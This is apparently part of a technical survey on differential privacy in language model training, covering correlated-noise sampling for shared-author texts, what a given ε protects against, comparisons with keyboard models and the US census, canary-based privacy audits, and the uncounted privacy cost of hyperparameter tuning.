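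### Correlated noise for shared texts

In the 2025 experiments on arXiv data, DP-SGD with random sampling beat BandMF, which uses correlated noise, at every ε from 4 to 64. BandMF was at a disadvantage because no practical method could account for both correlated noise and random sampling when texts had several authors.

The two sampling schemes previously used with BandMF do not adapt well to shared texts. Cyclic Poisson sampling would have to divide the people into b groups and discard every text shared by people in different groups. If every pair of people shared one text, only about 1/b of the texts would remain. Balls-in-bins sampling can keep all the texts, but the time to calculate its privacy guarantee grows exponentially with the number of texts per person.

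Dong and Ganesh solved this in 2026 by extending their b-min-sep scheme. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw each text independently with probability p.
2. Drop a drawn text if the software drew any text with a shared author in the previous b − 1 rounds.
3. Train on the texts that remain.

A drawn text blocks later ones even if step 2 drops it. If only texts used in training could block others, a co-author's paper might block one of Ana's papers early on, which would free another of her papers to take part later. Her participation could then follow a pattern that would not occur if hers were the only papers, and the privacy proof would fail. Dong and Ganesh conjecture that this less restrictive rule is also safe, but have not proved it.

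Under their rule, other people's texts can only reduce Ana's participation, so the worst case is a dataset that contains only her k papers. The software can calculate this case backwards from the last round, as in the version for single users, and the computing time grows only in proportion to k.

They tested the method by fine-tuning a very small BERT model on arXiv abstracts. They removed all single-author papers to make the problem harder. A cap of 2 then left about 300,000 training texts, including repeats. Training ran for 1,000 rounds with about 1,024 texts per round, and they repeated every setting 30 times.

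At ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, BandMF with the new sampling scheme had a lower loss than DP-SGD. It also beat BandMF without the privacy gain from sampling, and that version failed to train at ε = 2 or below. This changes the 2025 result for moderate and large privacy budgets, although the evidence comes from one dataset and one small model.

DP-SGD was still best at ε = 1. The tests of the new method used 2 to 32 bands, so even the weakest correlation tried was too strong for that budget.

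## What a given privacy budget protects against

Clipping and noise lower model quality, but they limit what an attacker can learn about any one privacy unit. An attacker may try to find out whether training used a certain person's data, which is called membership inference, or to recover the data itself. The same ε gives much weaker protection against membership inference than against recovery of a long secret.

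### Guessing whether training used someone's data

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the training data includes Ana's record. Apart from the small allowance δ, seeing the model can multiply the odds that it does by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts from even odds, the probability after seeing the model is therefore at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person's data was used in training can become at most 73% sure at ε = 1 and 99.995% sure at ε = 10. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives the same limit on an attack's precision, the share of its positive guesses that are right. If the attacker starts with a 1 in 1,000 suspicion, the limit is 0.27% at ε = 1 and 96% at ε = 10.

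At ε = 10 the formula rules out very little, but it describes the most revealing result training could produce, and such results are rare with Gaussian noise. Gaussian DP models the attacker's task as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ apart. An attacker who starts from even odds does best to guess the centre nearer the observed value, and is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

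The last column of the table applies this to the values of μ that *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives for each ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Limit on certainty after any result | Share of correct guesses at best, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 68% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% |
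| 10 | 99.995% | 84% |

For the 2022 Spanish keyboard model, ρ = 0.81, so μ = √(2ρ) = 1.27. The best possible attacker would be right 74% of the time about whether a user participated, although the published ε of 8.9 alone would allow an attacker to be right almost every time. The 74% is an average, and the attacker could still identify a few participants with confidence. An attacker who wrongly flags only one in 1,000 non-participants as participants could detect up to 3.5% of actual participants.

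### Recovering text

A membership guess has a 50% chance of being right to begin with, so an attacker needs little extra information to become nearly certain. The initial odds of recovering a secret are usually far lower. For example, the chance of guessing a random ten-digit phone number is one in ten billion. At ε = 10, access to the model can raise that chance by a factor of about 22,000, to one in 450,000, plus δ. Extracting text can therefore remain hard at a budget that barely limits membership inference, provided that the secret appears in only one privacy unit.

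Short secrets are easier to recover. A four-digit door code has 10,000 possible values, and at ε = 8.9 the basic definition allows a single guess to succeed up to 73% of the time. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Gaussian curve also limits attacks that reconstruct data. For the Spanish model, it lowers the limit to about 0.7%, which is still 70 times better than chance.

*VaultGemma* reports a direct test of extraction. The team prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about one million samples of training text and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens. They counted exact matches and near matches, which differed by up to 10%. They detected neither in VaultGemma, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some text. If the samples were independent, zero matches in a million would put the true rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence.

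The guarantee already makes this result likely. At ε = 2, training on a sequence can make the model at most about 7.4 times as likely to complete it, and a model that had not trained on the sequence would almost never produce the right 50 tokens by chance. The test is therefore most useful as a check that the software works. A random sample also contains few heavily repeated passages, the kind from which Diwan and colleagues later extracted text.

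Hiding whether a record was in the data does not always keep its content secret. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, showed this under PAC privacy, a different definition that limits what an attacker can infer from a model's outputs. They made some of their models memorize a planted string. With their attack, they could not tell whether the model behind the outputs was one of these, yet the system still produced the string. DP's protection is similarly limited when the same secret appears in several people's data.

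### The customary tiers

Xu and Zhang call a guarantee strong at ε = 1 and reasonable at ε = 10, as long as δ is small. These tiers come from a guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, which also has a third tier for weaker but finite guarantees. By early 2024, Google had launched more than 30 private keyboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, so the weakest guarantee fell outside the reasonable tier.

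The 73% limit supports calling ε = 1 strong. Any justification for calling ε = 10 reasonable has to come from the lower figures for Gaussian noise and from experience with real attacks, because the 99.995% limit doesn't support it.

The tiers can also rank models wrongly when δ differs. Gomez and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ protects better than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They recommend reporting μ, which can be compared directly.

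Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious way to convert advice written for guarantees with δ = 0. Under that rule, a limit of ε = 1 becomes μ = 0.2, or ρ = 0.02. Brazil's keyboard model with 12,000 phones per round meets this limit, with ρ = 0.014, while the 2022 Spanish model's ρ is about 40 times the limit.

### The comparison with the US census

A budget can also be compared with one that a public body has accepted, as McMahan and Thakurta did with the US census's ρ of 2.63. Every model in the first large set that Xu and colleagues trained for Gboard has a lower ρ, between 0.2 and 2. Gomez and colleagues calculated μ = 2.702 for the census from a budget allocation that the Bureau released in August 2022. This corresponds to a ρ of about 3.65, which is higher than the earlier figure, probably because the later allocation covers more tables. Under that later allocation, the best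 attacker could guess correctly 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the Spanish keyboard model.

The comparison with the census is weak evidence that the keyboard budgets are safe, partly because the privacy units differ. A census record holds a few facts, such as age, sex and race, while a phone may hold years of private messages.

The purposes differ too. Governments use census counts to draw electoral districts, which may justify a larger budget than better word suggestions would.

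Keyboard models also use the same people's data more often than a census does. If data from a German phone was used to train both the next-word model (ρ = 0.48) and the re-ranking model (ρ = 0.89), the combined ρ would be 1.37, and every retraining on that phone's data would add more.

### Audits of private language models

A privacy audit measures how much a trained model leaks. Researchers create test examples called canaries, put a random half of them in the training data and then attack the model to find out which canaries it was trained on. The attack's success rate gives a lower bound on ε.

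In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 with a proven ε of 4. They used 1,000 canaries, and their attack relied only on the probabilities that the finished model gave to text. The measured ε reached 1.01 at 99% confidence with the best canaries, which ended in a token that appeared nowhere else in the data. For Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, the best attacker guesses correctly 55% of the time at an ε of 1 and 68% of the time at an ε of 4.

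Some of this gap comes from the audit itself. The proven ε was 4 in every case, but the attack made only 100 guesses, so the measured ε could not have exceeded 2.99 even if every guess had been right. The choice of canary also matters greatly. Across four experiments, the measured ε at 95% confidence averaged 0.97 with the new tokens but only 0.09 with canaries that ended in random tokens. It fell to zero when training lasted ten steps, and also when the model learned to predict the whole text instead of only the canary's last token.

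*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger gap. In one test of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with a proven ε of 5, the measured ε averaged 0.09.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) show in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* that an audit can easily miss a leak. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on Enron emails with a noise multiplier of only 0.004. The proven μ was about 13,000, or 572 under a less pessimistic assumption. Either value means almost no formal protection.

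They treated a measured μ above 1.35 as worrying, since an attacker could detect 75% of the canaries in the training data with a false alarm rate of 25%. Only the new canaries, which a language model had written with its randomness turned up, exceeded that level. An engineer who used only the older types would have concluded that this noise level was safe.

### Whether low measured leakage justifies a larger budget

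One response to these gaps is to argue that the proven bound is too pessimistic, so developers can accept a larger ε to get a better model. Xu and Zhang write that audits suggest private models may protect people better than the worst-case guarantee implies. The proof assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate model and knows all the other data, which few real attackers could do. Mitchell and colleagues also found that even the tiny amount of noise they added clearly reduced measured leakage compared with clipping alone.

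The other response is to rely on the proven bound, because audits miss stronger attacks. Panda and colleagues raised the measured ε more than tenfold by changing only the canaries. When audits assume a more powerful attacker, the gap between measured and proven ε can nearly disappear. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* describes audits, mostly of image models, that came within 30% of the proven ε. Some of them let the attacker choose a canary's gradient directly, but others used only the final model.

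The same paper presents a version of DP-SGD that filters out unusual examples during training. It has the same proven ε as the ordinary version, but existing audits measure almost no leakage from it. The paper concludes that either the method's true privacy is better than the theory predicts or researchers need stronger audits.

The attacker assumed in the proof is more realistic in some systems than in others. Google released only VaultGemma's final weights. But in federated training, phones receive the current model, so someone who controls enough phones could collect many intermediate versions.

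There is a stronger case for relying on the proven bound than on audit results. An audit can prove that a model leaks, but it can't rule out leaks that its particular attack missed. Better attacks may appear after release, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Developers can still avoid much of the bound's overestimate of risk by using the full Gaussian guarantee instead of a single ε, which doesn't require assuming that attackers are weak.

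### Different leakage at the same ε

Two models with the same privacy guarantee can leak very different amounts of training data. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 models on profiles of invented authors, then asked the models what genre each author wrote in. At ε = 8, some training settings produced models that revealed over 80% of the genres, while others produced models that revealed few. All of these models achieved at least 90% of the largest quality gain.

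The guarantee covered single training samples, but each fact appeared in several paraphrased samples, so the high figure is consistent with the guarantee. It also shows that no one can guarantee how a model will behave from ε alone.

Engineers often raise the learning rate, the number of steps or the batch size to improve quality at a fixed ε, and each of these changes increased memorization. For a fixed amount of computation, however, using larger batches and fewer steps reduced memorization. The audit method of Panda and colleagues did not predict these differences, as its measured ε had a rank correlation of only −0.13 with memorization.

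### The uncounted cost of tuning

Published guarantees usually cover one training run, but developers often try many settings on the same private data and release the best model. The choice of settings can reveal something about the data. Hu and colleagues tried up to 60 combinations of settings for each Llama-2 experiment and, following earlier work, did not count the privacy loss from the search.

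By the addition rule, releasing the results of 60 runs with equal ρ would multiply ρ by 60 and the textbook ε by at least 7.7. Releasing only the best model can add much less privacy loss if the search follows a suitable private procedure, but it still adds some.

Google avoids part of this privacy loss by using simulations on public data to choose the noise level for its keyboard models. But some settings still come from users' data, such as the fixed clip norm for British English, which came from an earlier run on people's phones. If a phone took part in both runs, counting the earlier one could roughly double ρ.
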